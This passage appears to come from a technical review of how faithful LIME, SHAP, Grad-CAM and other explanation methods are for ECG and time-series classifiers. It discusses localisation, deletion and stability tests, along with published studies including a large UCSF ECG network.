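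So LIME can expose a planted shortcut, at least when the shortcut is a separate word. The program recognised every artificial word it was shown, whereas someone auditing an ECG network would have to notice that a highlighted stretch of baseline was suspicious. A shortcut like mains hum isn't even confined to one stretch.

### Premature beats in eight-second ECGs

Nobody can list what a deep ECG network uses, so Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used the beat labels in their data as the known answer. Their recordings came from Icentia11K, a public collection of single-lead ECGs from 11,000 patients in which every beat is labeled. An 18-layer convolutional network classified segments of about eight seconds (2,049 samples) as normal, as containing a premature atrial contraction (an early beat that starts in the atria) or as containing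 a premature ventricular contraction (one that starts in the ventricles). It was right about 90% of the time. They reasoned that a good map should highlight the premature beats.

They compared eleven explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. They used only recordings that the network had correctly classified as containing a premature beat, with a probability above 90%. That left about 3,270 recordings in each of five repeats, and each repeat used a newly trained network. They calculated three scores:

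- **Localisation score.** If the premature beats in a recording contain $n$ samples, take the $n$ samples that the map ranks highest. The score is the Jaccard index of the two sets.
- **Pointing game.** This is the share of recordings in which the single highest-ranked sample falls inside a premature beat.
- **Degradation score.** This is the average gap between the two deletion curves, as in the tests by Baer and colleagues. Suh and colleagues replaced windows of 16 samples with their own mean, and rescaled the network's output to run from 1 for the intact signal to 0 for the fully altered one.

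The table shows LIME, random scores and four of the other methods:

| Method | Localisation | Pointing game | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 0.340 | 0.423 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Saliency map | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |

LIME performed poorly at locating the premature beats. Its highest-ranked sample fell outside them in about two-thirds of the recordings. Its localisation score means roughly 22% of the samples it selected were in those beats, compared with 20% for random selection and 65% for Grad-CAM.

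LIME would look better if it were judged by the deletion test alone. Its degradation score is far above random and nearly half of Grad-CAM's, even though its localisation is close to chance.

The localisation score penalises precise maps, though. Suh and colleagues counted everything between the midpoints of the gaps on either side as part of a beat, so most of each beat is not QRS complex. Suppose a recording contains two premature beats that together span 380 samples, about the average in this test, and the network uses only their QRS complexes, which take up 60 samples. A perfectly faithful map would rank those 60 first and the rest in no particular order, and would score only about 0.17. Grad-CAM's broad, smooth maps suit this score much better, which probably explains part of its lead. The pointing game is fairer because the same faithful map would score 1, so LIME's 0.340 on it is the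 more worrying result.

A low score for LIME could mean that it correctly explained a network that used some other part of the signal. Suh and colleagues restricted the test to confident, correct predictions so that a low score would reflect the explanation and not a poor classifier, but a network can be confident and correct for an unexpected reason. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM provide better evidence of what the networks used. Applied to the same networks, each method put its top sample inside a premature beat about 70% of the time. Neither has access to the beat labels, so the networks probably did rely mostly on those beats. Checks by Wagner and colleagues favoured plain saliency maps over Grad-CAM, but integrated gradients alone supports the same conclusion.

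The published average of LIME's three scores is 0.2497, but the scores themselves average 0.295, so two digits were probably swapped. Saliency maps and guided backpropagation have identical scores to four decimal places even though they compute different things, which suggests that at least one of them may not have run as intended. Neither oddity changes LIME's individual scores.

### The cost of scoring every sample

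Suh and colleagues do not say whether their LIME scored single samples or windows, and the choice could account for much of their result. With single samples, LIME would have to estimate 2,049 weights from changes too small to affect the network much. A lasso penalty would then set most of the weights to zero, and the samples with zero weight would be ranked arbitrarily. That would fit their finding that the top-ranked sample was right more often than chance while the localisation score, which depends on several hundred samples, was near random.

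If Suh and colleagues instead used windows of about a tenth of a second, their result would be much stronger evidence against LIME, because that is close to how Neves and colleagues used it on heartbeats. As it stands, the test is strong evidence against LIME as Suh and colleagues ran it and weaker evidence against LIME with sensible windows.

Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) do state their settings in *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*. Their network separated normal from abnormal twelve-lead ECGs using 400 samples from each lead, so each map had 4,800 scores. LIME treated every time step as a separate part and used 500 altered signals, while KernelSHAP used 100, so both had far fewer altered signals than weights to estimate. Integrated gradients agreed best with the parts that experts had marked, which is unsurprising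 given how few altered signals the other two methods used.

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2023) provides a more revealing comparison. LIME was not among the six methods tested, but KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling were. These two estimate the same quantity in different ways. KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate to altered signals, while Shapley value sampling adds parts of the signal one at a time in random orders and averages the change in output that each part causes. Both methods used the same replacement values, the average signal at each time step.

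They trained three kinds of network (recurrent, convolutional and transformer) on artificial signals, on recordings from a vehicle subsystem and on twelve-lead ECGs. The ECG networks looked for right bundle branch block, a fault in the pathway to the right ventricle, in an averaged beat from each lead. To score an explanation, Turbé and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked time steps with noise and measured how quickly the network's output fell. The networks had seen similar noise in training, so the altered signals were not unfamiliar to them. Higher scores are better:

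| Method | Artificial signals, transformer | ECGs, transformer | ECGs, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.943 | 0.619 | 0.341 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.929 | 0.581 | 0.313 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.362 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| Random | 0.407 | 0.156 | 0.047 |

KernelSHAP came last of the six methods in all nine combinations of network and dataset, and it was worse than random in four. The problem must be how KernelSHAP estimated Shapley values, because Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same values, was the best method in most of the same tests. KernelSHAP likely used too few altered signals for the number of scores it had to estimate, since each artificial signal had 3,000 time steps. Shapley value sampling was the slowest of the six methods.

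Even the better methods were better at ranking time steps by importance than at measuring how much each one contributed. Turbé and colleagues checked whether the time steps that received, say, 10% of the positive relevance accounted for 10% of the drop in output. None of the six methods passed this check consistently.

### When the network uses another part

Turbé and colleagues knew which part of each artificial signal was relevant, but they chose not to score maps by how much they overlapped with that part. They argue that a network may need only some of the planted information and may also use information elsewhere in the signal.

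Their own signals illustrate the first problem. Each one-second signal has six channels, and two randomly chosen channels each contain a 0.2-second burst of a sine wave at 10 to 50 cycles per second. The network has to decide whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. If one burst has a frequency of 50, the answer is yes whatever the other frequency is, so the network can ignore the second burst. It can also ignore most of the first, because a few of its ten cycles would be enough to identify the frequency. A map that highlighted three cycles of one burst could therefore be perfectly faithful and still miss most of the planted bursts.

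An experiment on real ECGs shows the second problem. In *Quantified Explainability*, Varandas, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) plotted six consecutive heartbeats as one image and labelled it normal or abnormal according to a single beat. One network learned to label the last beat and another the first. The researchers measured how much of each explanation map's total score fell in a rectangle around the labelled beat. A map with no focus would have about 10% of its score there. Saliency maps had about 30% for the last-beat network and 25% for the first-beat network, while Grad-CAM maps had about 23% and 9%. The tests did not include LIME or any other local surrogate.

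The label was designed to depend on only one beat, but most of the explanation score fell on other parts of the signal. Poor explanations may account for some of this, but Varandas and colleagues suggest that the networks may have measured the distance between beats, which is a reasonable way to recognise an early beat. The network that labelled the last beat had the beats leading up to it as input, and it was also slightly more accurate (93.7% against 91.7%). A further test would be needed to tell how much of the spread was error and how much came from correctly explaining a network that used the rhythm.

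The same doubt applies to premature atrial contractions in the test by Suh and colleagues. These beats often have normal-looking QRS complexes and are identifiable by their early timing. A network that measured the timing would also need the preceding beat, which lies outside the target.

Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, used a task in which the relevant part of the signal is more narrowly defined. Their network predicted measurements such as interval lengths and wave heights, whose definitions identify that part. The QT interval, for example, runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. Medical experts judged the maps from nine gradient-based methods, and the researchers also ran a deletion-style test. The results of the two evaluations differed considerably, and the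 best method varied with the measurement. None of the nine methods was a local surrogate such as LIME.

Even in this task, the network could use other parts of the signal. The QT interval gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so a network given several beats could estimate the interval partly from their spacing. An expert would then give a low score to a map that highlighted the spacing, even though the map correctly showed what the network used.

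### Planted patterns and distractors

Researchers have much more control with artificial signals. They can choose exactly where to put the pattern that defines the class, and they can add distractors, which are conspicuous features unrelated to the class.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used four such datasets to test *ShapeX*, their own explanation method. ShapeX learns a small set of characteristic shapes from the training data and cuts each signal into segments where those shapes occur. It then estimates the Shapley value of each segment, replacing removed segments with a straight line. The method closely resembles KernelSHAP with carefully chosen windows. The main comparison included integrated gradients and several methods designed for time series, but not LIME or KernelSHAP.

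Huang and colleagues scored each map by how well it ranked the marked samples above the rest, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of the signal that is marked. ShapeX had the best score on all four datasets. TimeX++, a rival method, scored 0.639 when the planted pattern was taller than the background but only 0.368 on the matching dataset where the pattern was the same height. Huang and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to mark values as important because they are unusual. A test on ECGs could easily hide this fault, because the QRS complex is usually both the tallest part of the beat and the part the map is expected to highlight.

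The ShapeX paper includes an ECG test in which the QRS complexes are the part of the signal known to be important. ShapeX scored 0.723, TimeX++ 0.660 and integrated gradients 0.418. The paper also reports scores for reduced versions of ShapeX, to show which components mattered. Filling gaps with zeros instead of a straight line made little difference (0.709). Using shapes from another learning method lowered the score to 0.472, so the choice of segments mattered far more than the choice of filling.

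One of the reduced versions reveals a serious weakness in the test. It left out the segments and Shapley values and used only a map of where the learned shapes matched the signal. As Huang and colleagues describe it, this map is computed from the signal and the learned shapes, which come from the labelled training data, without running the network being explained. It still scored 0.698, higher than every rival method. A map can therefore do very well on this ECG test without containing any information about the network. The full method does use the network, but its high score can't show how much that contributes.

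Better segments may still help. On two other datasets, Huang and colleagues replaced ShapeX's segments with equal windows, and ShapeX did clearly worse on a test that removed the least important time steps first. But Papadeas and colleagues found that, for SHAP, equal windows usually matched or beat more elaborate segments. Neither result involved LIME or ECGs, so the best windows for an ECG remain uncertain.

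Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) included distractors in their tests of *AnchorMoE*, a network that explains itself. It divides the signal into patches, and its output is exactly the sum of the patches' contributions. They compared these contributions with maps from eight other methods, again without LIME or KernelSHAP. The table gives the same kind of score as in the ShapeX tests for two of their four artificial datasets. In one the signals had shifts in the surrounding context, and in the other they had a conspicuous distractor:

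| Method | Context shifts | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.199 | 0.392 |
| Plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.512 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.734 |
| FIT (alters the input) | 0.353 | 0.578 |
| AnchorMoE's own contributions | 0.584 | 0.799 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. FIT beat integrated gradients when the context shifted and lost to it when there was a distractor. A benchmark with only one kind of artificial signal could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method for another kind. This matters for ECGs, which contain both a drifting baseline and conspicuous spikes.

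AnchorMoE itself scored only 0.584, well short of 1, even though its contributions are part of the calculation that produces the prediction and so show exactly how the patches were added up. Some of the gap may arise because patches are longer than the planted pattern and because each patch's contribution depends a little on the rest of the signal. The remainder would have to come from the network relying on unmarked parts. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful explanation of a badly grounded model will accurately show its reliance on background noise. AnchorMoE's score therefore suggests that much of the apparent unfaithfulness in these tests may come from the network's behaviour rather than from the explanations.

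### Answers marked by experts

Most real diagnoses have no planted pattern to check against, so researchers ask experts to mark the important parts of the signal. Dobiczek and colleagues had two experts mark 20 ECGs without seeing the original diagnosis or the network's prediction. They compared the marks with the explanation maps using the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared samples divided by the total number of samples in the two sets. The best maps for the twelve-lead network scored 0.47. Projecting the maps onto CineECG, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the path of the heart's electrical activity, raised the score to 0.56.

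These scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the method, processing and cut-off that gave the best agreement on the same 20 cases. More importantly, the experts' marks show what a person would use, so agreement with them measures plausibility. Dobiczek and colleagues call the marks a ground truth, but they are a ground truth only for the diagnosis, not for what the network used.

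The projected maps agreed with the experts slightly better when the network and the experts reached different diagnoses (0.57) than when they reached the same one (0.50). The ordinary twelve-lead maps showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that the map can highlight the abnormal region even when the network's final step gets the diagnosis wrong. With 20 cases, the difference may be due to chance, but a clinician would have gained nothing in these cases by trusting the network more when its map looked sensible.

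### Checking that the network uses the planted part

A researcher can address the main weakness of these tests by first checking that the network uses the part of the signal known to be important. For example, in a recording that the network has classified as containing a premature ventricular contraction, the researcher can replace the premature beat with a normal beat from the same patient, at the normal time. If the classification changes to normal, the network depended on that beat or its timing. If it doesn't change, the recording should not count against a map that highlights something else. Suh and colleagues selected recordings by the network's accuracy and confidence, which don't show whether it used the important part of the signal.

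The check is easier if the researcher plants a shortcut in the training data. Varam and colleagues did this with mains hum, but hum fills the whole recording, so it would be a poor test of whether a map highlights the right part of the signal. A brief artificial spike on the flat baseline before each QRS complex would work better. The researcher would add the spike to most of the training ECGs with one diagnosis, confirm that inserting it into other recordings changes the network's output, then check whether LIME ranks the window with the spike first. Moving the spike to a different place in each recording would prevent a map from succeeding just by favouring one position. Keeping the spike small would also make a map that favours tall waves fail.

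Such a test would address an auditor's question much more directly than overlap with premature beats does, because it measures whether the method would have exposed a fault. It would also let researchers compare single samples, fixed windows and whole waves on the same network. Even the evaluation by Arends and colleagues, which covered 12 methods and 873,710 ECGs, had no planted or labelled answer in any of its four experiments.

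Planted answers would be at least as useful for EEGs, which lack such clear landmarks. *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* compares seven techniques on EEG networks, out of concern that how accurately their results reflect a model's decisions is poorly understood. A researcher could simulate a source in one part of the brain and train a network to detect it. But activity from one source reaches many electrodes at once, so the planted answer would cover several channels, while the network might need only one. Before deciding whether an explanation was wrong, the researcher would have to silence the source in each channel separately to find out which channels the network used.

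## Repeated runs, retrained networks and rival methods

Most trained ECG networks have no planted shortcut to check an explanation against. Researchers can still produce a second explanation and see whether it agrees with the first. What a disagreement proves depends on what changed between the two:

| What changes | Why the maps may differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing: LIME runs again on the same network and signal | LIME drew different random masks |
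| The signal, slightly | Sampling error, or the network responds differently to the new signal |
| The network, retrained from new random weights | Sampling error, or the new network relies on different parts of the signal |
| The explanation method | The methods measure different things, or at least one is inaccurate |

Knab and colleagues group most of these under LIME's stability problem. They warn that when an explanation changes, a person may not know whether the method or the network caused it. Only repeated runs avoid this doubt, because they keep the network and the signal the same.

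### Why two runs of LIME differ

Each run of LIME fits its surrogate to a new random set of masks. If all $N$ altered signals count equally and the fit has no penalty, the standard error of a window's weight is roughly

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the network's. The standard error is the typical distance between the weight from one run and the value it would settle on with unlimited samples. In the three-window beat, the surrogate for the network that needs both waves is always off by 0.2. Its weights therefore have a standard error of 0.04 with 100 altered beats and 0.013 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many network runs.

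For the network that adds 0.4 for each wave, $s$ is zero, so any adequate set of masks gives the same weights. With a fixed replacement value, LIME's weights vary between runs only when its surrogate can't reproduce the network, so instability is partly a symptom of poor fit.

A narrow kernel increases the variation because most of the altered signals get almost no weight. A standard formula, $(\sum_j \pi_j)^2/\sum_j \pi_j^2$, estimates how many equally weighted signals would carry the same information. For nine windows and 1,000 random masks, the estimate is about 870 at $\sigma = 2$, 175 at $\sigma = 1$ and 3 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

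Long recordings cause a different problem. With 150 windows, a random mask removes 75 on average and almost never fewer than 55, so none of the altered signals is close to the original. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* shows a similar failure on a credit-scoring model, where LIME gave almost all 100 variables similar, low weights. The paper's explanation is that distances become nearly equal when there are many variables, so the kernel can't separate near inputs from distant ones.

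### Measuring and reducing the variation

The same paper proposes two indices for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether LIME selects the same features each time. Suppose LIME runs $m$ times and keeps $p$ windows in each run, and let $F_a$ be the set it keeps in run $a$. Then

$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}.$$

The VSI is the average share of selected windows that two runs have in common. A VSI of 100% means that every run selected the same windows. However, choosing three of nine windows at random would give 33% on average, and keeping all nine would always give 100%.

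The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) checks whether the weights themselves are statistically equal across runs, using confidence intervals built from the theoretical spread of the ridge weights. Intervals based on few altered signals are wide, so two runs could count as equal even if their coloured traces look different. Reporting the actual spread of the weights alongside the CSI would keep readers from mistaking wide intervals for stable weights.

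More samples don't always raise the VSI. In the three-window beat, the P wave and the QRS complex have exactly equal weights. If LIME is limited to one window, random sampling decides which, and the VSI stays near 50% however many masks it draws. ECG leads record so much of the same information that near-ties are probably common. Showing both windows would be a better solution than making LIME choose consistently.

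In *ALIME*, Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) explained the same case ten times on each of three tabular medical datasets and measured the standard deviation of each weight. They say that drawing more inputs makes LIME more stable but reduces its local fidelity. Fidelity need not fall, because with a fixed kernel and replacement value, extra masks only bring the weights closer to the same limit. A surrogate fitted to very few signals can overfit them, so a drop in its score may mean that the earlier score was too high.

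Their remedy measures distance in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. It gave steadier weights and a better fit than LIME on all three datasets. On an ECG, this distance might give less weight to beats with unnatural gaps, but they did not test it on signals.

*OptiLIME* (2020) instead adjusts the kernel width to find the most stable explanation that still reaches a required surrogate fit, measured by $R^2$. This makes the trade-off between stability and fit explicit, but the resulting map can be uninformative. For the three-window network that needs only one of the two waves, a wide kernel gives the steadiest weights and the highest $R^2$, but its map is identical to the one for the network that needs both.

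Removing the randomness doesn't make an explanation more accurate either. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, including its errors. Some variants of LIME also give the same answer every time, because they replace random inputs with groups of training cases, but *Statistical stability indices for LIME* warns that they may approximate the model badly where there are few training cases. For a heartbeat cut into nine windows, it is better to run the network on all 512 masks, which removes the sampling error.

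### B-LIME resamples whole heartbeats

Abdullah, Zahid and colleagues (2023) designed B-LIME, a version of LIME for ECGs. They blame LIME's instability mainly on its random alterations, though they say its linear surrogate and feature selection may contribute. They also object that drawing each value independently produces unrealistic signals, because neighbouring points in an ECG depend on one another.

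B-LIME works in three steps:

1. Find the QRS complexes in the recording and cut out a window around each one, so that every piece is a heartbeat.
2. Draw heartbeats at random from this collection, with replacement, and run the network on them.
3. Train a random forest to predict the network's labels from the heartbeats, then colour the trace according to how important each part is to the forest.

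The resampled signals are real heartbeats from the same patient, so they avoid the flat gaps and sudden steps that are one of the main objections to LIME. However, B-LIME no longer changes one part of a beat while leaving the rest alone, which is how LIME measures that part's effect. Suppose a patient's ectopic beats all have both a broad QRS complex and an inverted T wave. The forest could separate them from normal beats using either feature, regardless of which one the network uses. B-LIME could then highlight the T wave even if changing it would not affect the network's output. If the network gives every beat in the recording the same label, the forest cannot learn which features matter.

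Abdullah and colleagues tested B-LIME on a network that sorted MIT-BIH heartbeats into four types. *B-LIME* reports 99% accuracy on the test data, but an F1 score of only 0.78 for the least accurately classified type. An analysis of variance found a highly significant difference between B-LIME and LIME ($F = 188.8$, with 358 residual degrees of freedom). This test can show that the two methods give different values, but not which is closer to what the network uses.

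The test wasn't independent, because the same team designed B-LIME, trained the network and ran the comparison. The version of LIME they describe also treats a signal like tabular data, drawing Gaussian values for each point. Beating that version would not show that B-LIME is better than LIME with sensible windows, which Neves and colleagues had already used on heartbeats.

*Sig-Lime* (2024), a later ECG variant, reports no variation between runs, with a test statistic of 0.0 and a p-value of 1. This is surprising because the method adds random noise and fits a random forest. The random seed may have been fixed, or the test may have compared average importance scores. Software usually scales a forest's scores to add up to 1, so their average would be the same in every run even if the runs highlighted different waves.

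The paper also presents a smaller average distance between the altered signals and the original (0.49, compared with 17.24 for LIME) as better local fidelity. However, this distance doesn't show whether the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs.

### Small changes to the signal

Adding a little noise to an ECG shouldn't usually change its explanation much. If it does, either the explanation method is erratic or the network has started to rely on something else. Deleting the highlighted windows from both the original and the noisy ECG would help to show which. If the network responds to the deletions in the same way for both, the explanation probably changed because of the method.

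In *CoLaX*, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) tested their own method this way. CoLaX builds on ShapeX but also considers the whole recording when choosing which segments to score, because the same spike may mean something different during exercise than at rest.

They added noise, shifted the signals by one to five samples, and scaled their height by up to 20% in either direction. They kept only altered signals that the network still gave the same label. The table shows the rank correlation between the maps before and after each change, and the Jaccard index of their highest-ranked samples:

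| Change | Rank correlation | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.989 | 0.881 |
| Time shift | 0.961 | 0.723 |
| Scaling | 0.985 | 0.842 |

The overlap was lowest after time shifts, but even faithful maps would show some of that drop. If a pattern moves by five samples, its highlight should move too, and a sample-by-sample comparison counts this movement as disagreement. Shifting the second map back before comparing would correct for this.

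The high rank correlations may also partly reflect how CoLaX builds its maps. CoLaX scores every point outside its segments as zero. If most of a signal lies outside them both before and after the change, the maps will agree over most of their length even if the scores inside the segments change. A separately trained part of CoLaX also chooses the segments, so some of the stability may come from that part and not from the network.

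These results come from four artificial datasets, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same test on any rival method, so the results can't show whether CoLaX is more stable than LIME or how either behaves on ECGs. CoLaX scored slightly higher than ShapeX on the ECG test with marked QRS complexes, 0.741 to 0.723. But a version of ShapeX that never ran the network had scored 0.698 on the same test.

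### Ninety ECG networks in Utrecht

Arends and colleagues, at the University Medical Center Utrecht, carried out the largest of these comparisons, using 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. For each ECG, the recording software had combined ten seconds of beats into one representative beat, which removes variation between beats. They chose nine diagnostic classes, including atrial fibrillation and both types of bundle branch block. For each class they trained ten networks with the same design but different random starting weights, making 90 in all. The average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was above 0.95 for every class, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

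The study tested 12 explanation methods and produced more than 1.5 million maps. Most of the methods use gradients, including plain saliency maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the signal. The study also included Grad-CAM and Shapley value sampling, but not LIME or KernelSHAP.

**Agreement between methods.** The first experiment compared maps from different methods for the same network and ECG. GradientSHAP and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, which are closely related, had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between unrelated families of methods were uniformly low. Neither result is much evidence for or against faithfulness. Two methods that do nearly the same calculation will agree even if both are misleading. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong if they measure different quantities.

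**Agreement between retrained networks.** The second experiment compared the maps that one method produced for the ten networks trained for the same diagnosis. The average correlation was 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a gradient method, and 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Most of the other methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Even for normal sinus rhythm, which Arends and colleagues considered a simple task, the average over all methods was only 0.57.

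They treat this as a weakness of the methods, citing the principle that functionally equivalent models should get similar explanations. But two networks with the same accuracy aren't necessarily equivalent. If one recognises right bundle branch block from lead V1 and another from lead V6, faithful maps of the two should differ. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that training can lead to different but equally valid internal representations.

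They could separate the two causes by replacing the same wave in the same ECG for all ten networks. If the outputs changed by similar amounts but the maps differed, the maps would be at fault. Without that check, the low correlations are a good reason not to draw medical conclusions from a single network's map, because another training run might have highlighted a different wave. The correlations are weaker evidence that the map misrepresents its own network.

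**Dependence on the network's weights.** In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random values, one layer at a time, starting at the output. An explanation that reflects what the network learned should change as those weights are replaced. The correlation between the new and original maps fell for every method within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's AUROC. It ended near zero for most methods, but not for saliency maps, SmoothGrad or guided backpropagation.

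Arends and colleagues conclude that these three methods don't depend fully on what the network has learned. The warning is reasonable, but a network with random weights still receives the same ECG, and its filters may respond strongly to the steep QRS complex just as the trained ones do. A faithful map of the random network could therefore resemble a faithful map of the trained one. A plain saliency map is by definition the exact slope of the network's output, so it must depend on the weights.

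**Altering the highest-ranked samples.** The fourth experiment was a deletion test. In 30 steps, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked 1% of samples with values interpolated from their neighbours plus some noise. After they had altered 30% of the input, the AUROC was:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient × input, saliency maps | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
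| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

Altering the samples that SmoothGrad ranked highest left the networks performing no better than chance, while altering those that Grad-CAM ranked highest had little effect. The test suits SmoothGrad because it adds noise, and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity to small changes in noisy signals. The researchers report no figure for randomly chosen samples, so it isn't clear whether Grad-CAM's ranking was better than a random one.

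SmoothGrad came first on both consistency and deletion but kept some correlation after the network's weights were randomized. Its consistency might come partly from the shape of the ECG, which is the same whichever network reads it. Its deletion result is harder to explain this way, although Arends and colleagues did not compare it with a rule that always highlights the QRS complex.

These experiments can't show how faithful LIME is. Of the 12 methods, Shapley value sampling is the most similar to LIME, but it averages over different combinations of missing parts and doesn't fit a surrogate model. The retraining result is the most relevant to LIME. If networks trained on the same data rely on different parts of the ECG, LIME's maps should also differ between them, and a single LIME map can't establish which wave matters for a disease.

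Anyone repeating that experiment with LIME would have to allow for LIME's sampling error. If explanations from two runs on one network had a correlation of only 0.8, the correlation between explanations from retrained networks would average about 0.8 even if the networks were identical.

### LIME and SHAP on three arrhythmia datasets

In *Unified Time Series Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bragança (2025) tested LIME, SHAP and saliency maps on models that label heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The models were a convolutional network, a network with both convolutional and recurrent layers, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Bragança trained them on two public arrhythmia datasets from the MIT-BIH collections and tested them on different patients from a third public dataset, from St Petersburg. The thesis concludes that SHAP is more faithful and more stable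 than LIME.

The clearest evidence is a deletion test on XGBoost. Before deletion, the model recognised 85.2% of the abnormal beats. At the mildest of three settings, removing the points SHAP ranked highest reduced this to 26.6%, while removing LIME's top points reduced it only to 82.0%. At the strongest setting, the figures were 14.2% for SHAP and 38.5% for LIME.

But the comparison was unequal. For XGBoost, Bragança used a version of SHAP that works directly from the structure of the trees, whereas LIME used only the model's outputs. LIME also scored 128 time points from 2,000 altered signals, or about 16 signals per weight, compared with about 111 per weight in the study by Neves and colleagues.

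Scoring single points instead of windows makes sampling error much more serious. If the effect of a 24-point window is spread evenly over its points, each point has only 1/24 of the effect, but the error in each weight stays roughly the same. Restoring the original ratio of effect to error would take about $24^2 = 576$ times as many altered signals.

The thesis reports exactly the same counts of correct and incorrect beats for both neural networks after SHAP deletion, at all three settings. Two different networks are very unlikely to produce identical counts, so at least one set is almost certainly wrong.

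Bragança also checked whether the highlighted points fell within segments that experts had marked as relevant. When the maps were limited to scores above 0.5, SHAP scored 77% to 83% and LIME scored 70% to 71%. The marked segments were so broad that Bragança expected even noisy maps to score about 70%, so LIME did little better than a noisy map. This fits the poor localisation that Suh and colleagues found, though single-point scoring may have contributed to both results.

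The evidence on stability is less clear. Bragança compares maps from different models and different explanation methods, not repeated runs of one method on one model, so the results don't measure LIME's sampling error. The thesis's final discussion also contradicts itself about noise, describing LIME and saliency maps as less robust to it than SHAP in one passage and as more stable in the next.

In another test, Bragança retrained the models on randomly shuffled labels and compared the new maps with the originals. SHAP did best because its maps changed most consistently, LIME did moderately well and saliency maps did worst. A method that passes this test isn't necessarily faithful, because a method that produced random noise would also give a different map each time. Running each method twice on the same model would show how much of the change came from the labels.

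### Why the rankings conflict

Grad-CAM was the best method in the tests by Suh and colleagues and the weakest in the Utrecht deletion test. The size of the features it had to find is a more likely reason than the type of test. Suh and colleagues used eight-second recordings, in which a blurred map could still pick out one early beat among several normal ones. In Utrecht, each input was a single beat, so a useful map had to separate one wave from the next. The choice between localisation and deletion can't fully explain the difference, because Grad-CAM also led the deletion test that Suh and colleagues ran.

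The Utrecht network repeatedly halves its time resolution, so each value in its last layer would also combine at least two seconds of signal, which is longer than most heartbeats. If the Grad-CAM maps came from that layer, they could hardly have distinguished a P wave from a T wave.

The deletion tests also differed. Suh and colleagues replaced windows of 16 samples with their mean, which suits a method that highlights broad regions. Arends and colleagues altered individual samples and added noise, which suits a method that finds the most sensitive points. The two rankings are compatible if Grad-CAM is good at finding a beat but poor at finding details within it.

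The conflict over LIME and SHAP is only partial. Neves and colleagues found that SHAP did better than LIME in the zeroing test on their main network, as Bragança did, but that LIME did far better on their four-class network. The studies also tested the methods differently. Neves and colleagues gave both methods the same nine windows, used KernelSHAP, and recalculated F1 after altering a single window. Bragança scored single points, used other versions of SHAP, and counted the abnormal beats that the model still recognised as increasing numbers of points were removed. Neither study therefore supports the general conclusion that SHAP is better than LIME.

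A fairer comparison would give LIME and KernelSHAP the same windows, replacement values and network runs, then repeat the test on several retrained networks. For a heartbeat divided into nine windows, giving both methods all 512 possible masks would also eliminate sampling error.

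## How published studies used explanations to judge classifiers

In most published studies that apply LIME to body signals, researchers train a network, run LIME on some recordings, and present the maps as evidence that the network has learned medically sound patterns. These studies don't test LIME itself, so they are best read as case reports.

### A million ECGs from San Francisco

The strongest favourable case is a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study published in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2021. Hughes, Olgin and colleagues, who summarise the study in *Explainable AI for ECGs*, trained a convolutional network on about a million twelve-lead ECGs that the hospital had recorded between 2003 and 2018. The labels were the diagnoses that cardiologists had confirmed in routine care. On 91,440 test ECGs from 32,576 patients, the network reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 for 32 of 38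 diagnoses.

For a second comparison, three heart rhythm specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each ECG. Measured against their diagnoses, the network had a higher average F1 score than both the routine cardiologist diagnoses and MUSE, a widely used commercial program, in all five diagnostic categories. Cardiologists still did better on a few conditions, including atrial fibrillation (0.881 to 0.847). These results are good evidence of the network's accuracy and do not depend on any explanation.

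The team then used LIME to show which segments in which leads drove particular diagnoses. Hughes and colleagues write that "in many cases" the segments matched the known physiology of the disease, and they take this to show that the network had learned patterns that "make sense". The senior author, Geoffrey Tison, told Fernandez in *AI Algorithm Matches Cardiologists' Expertise, While Explaining Its Decisions* that the study's own physicians reviewed the highlighted segments. He added that explanations may make doctors and patients more likely to understand the diagnoses and therefore trust them.

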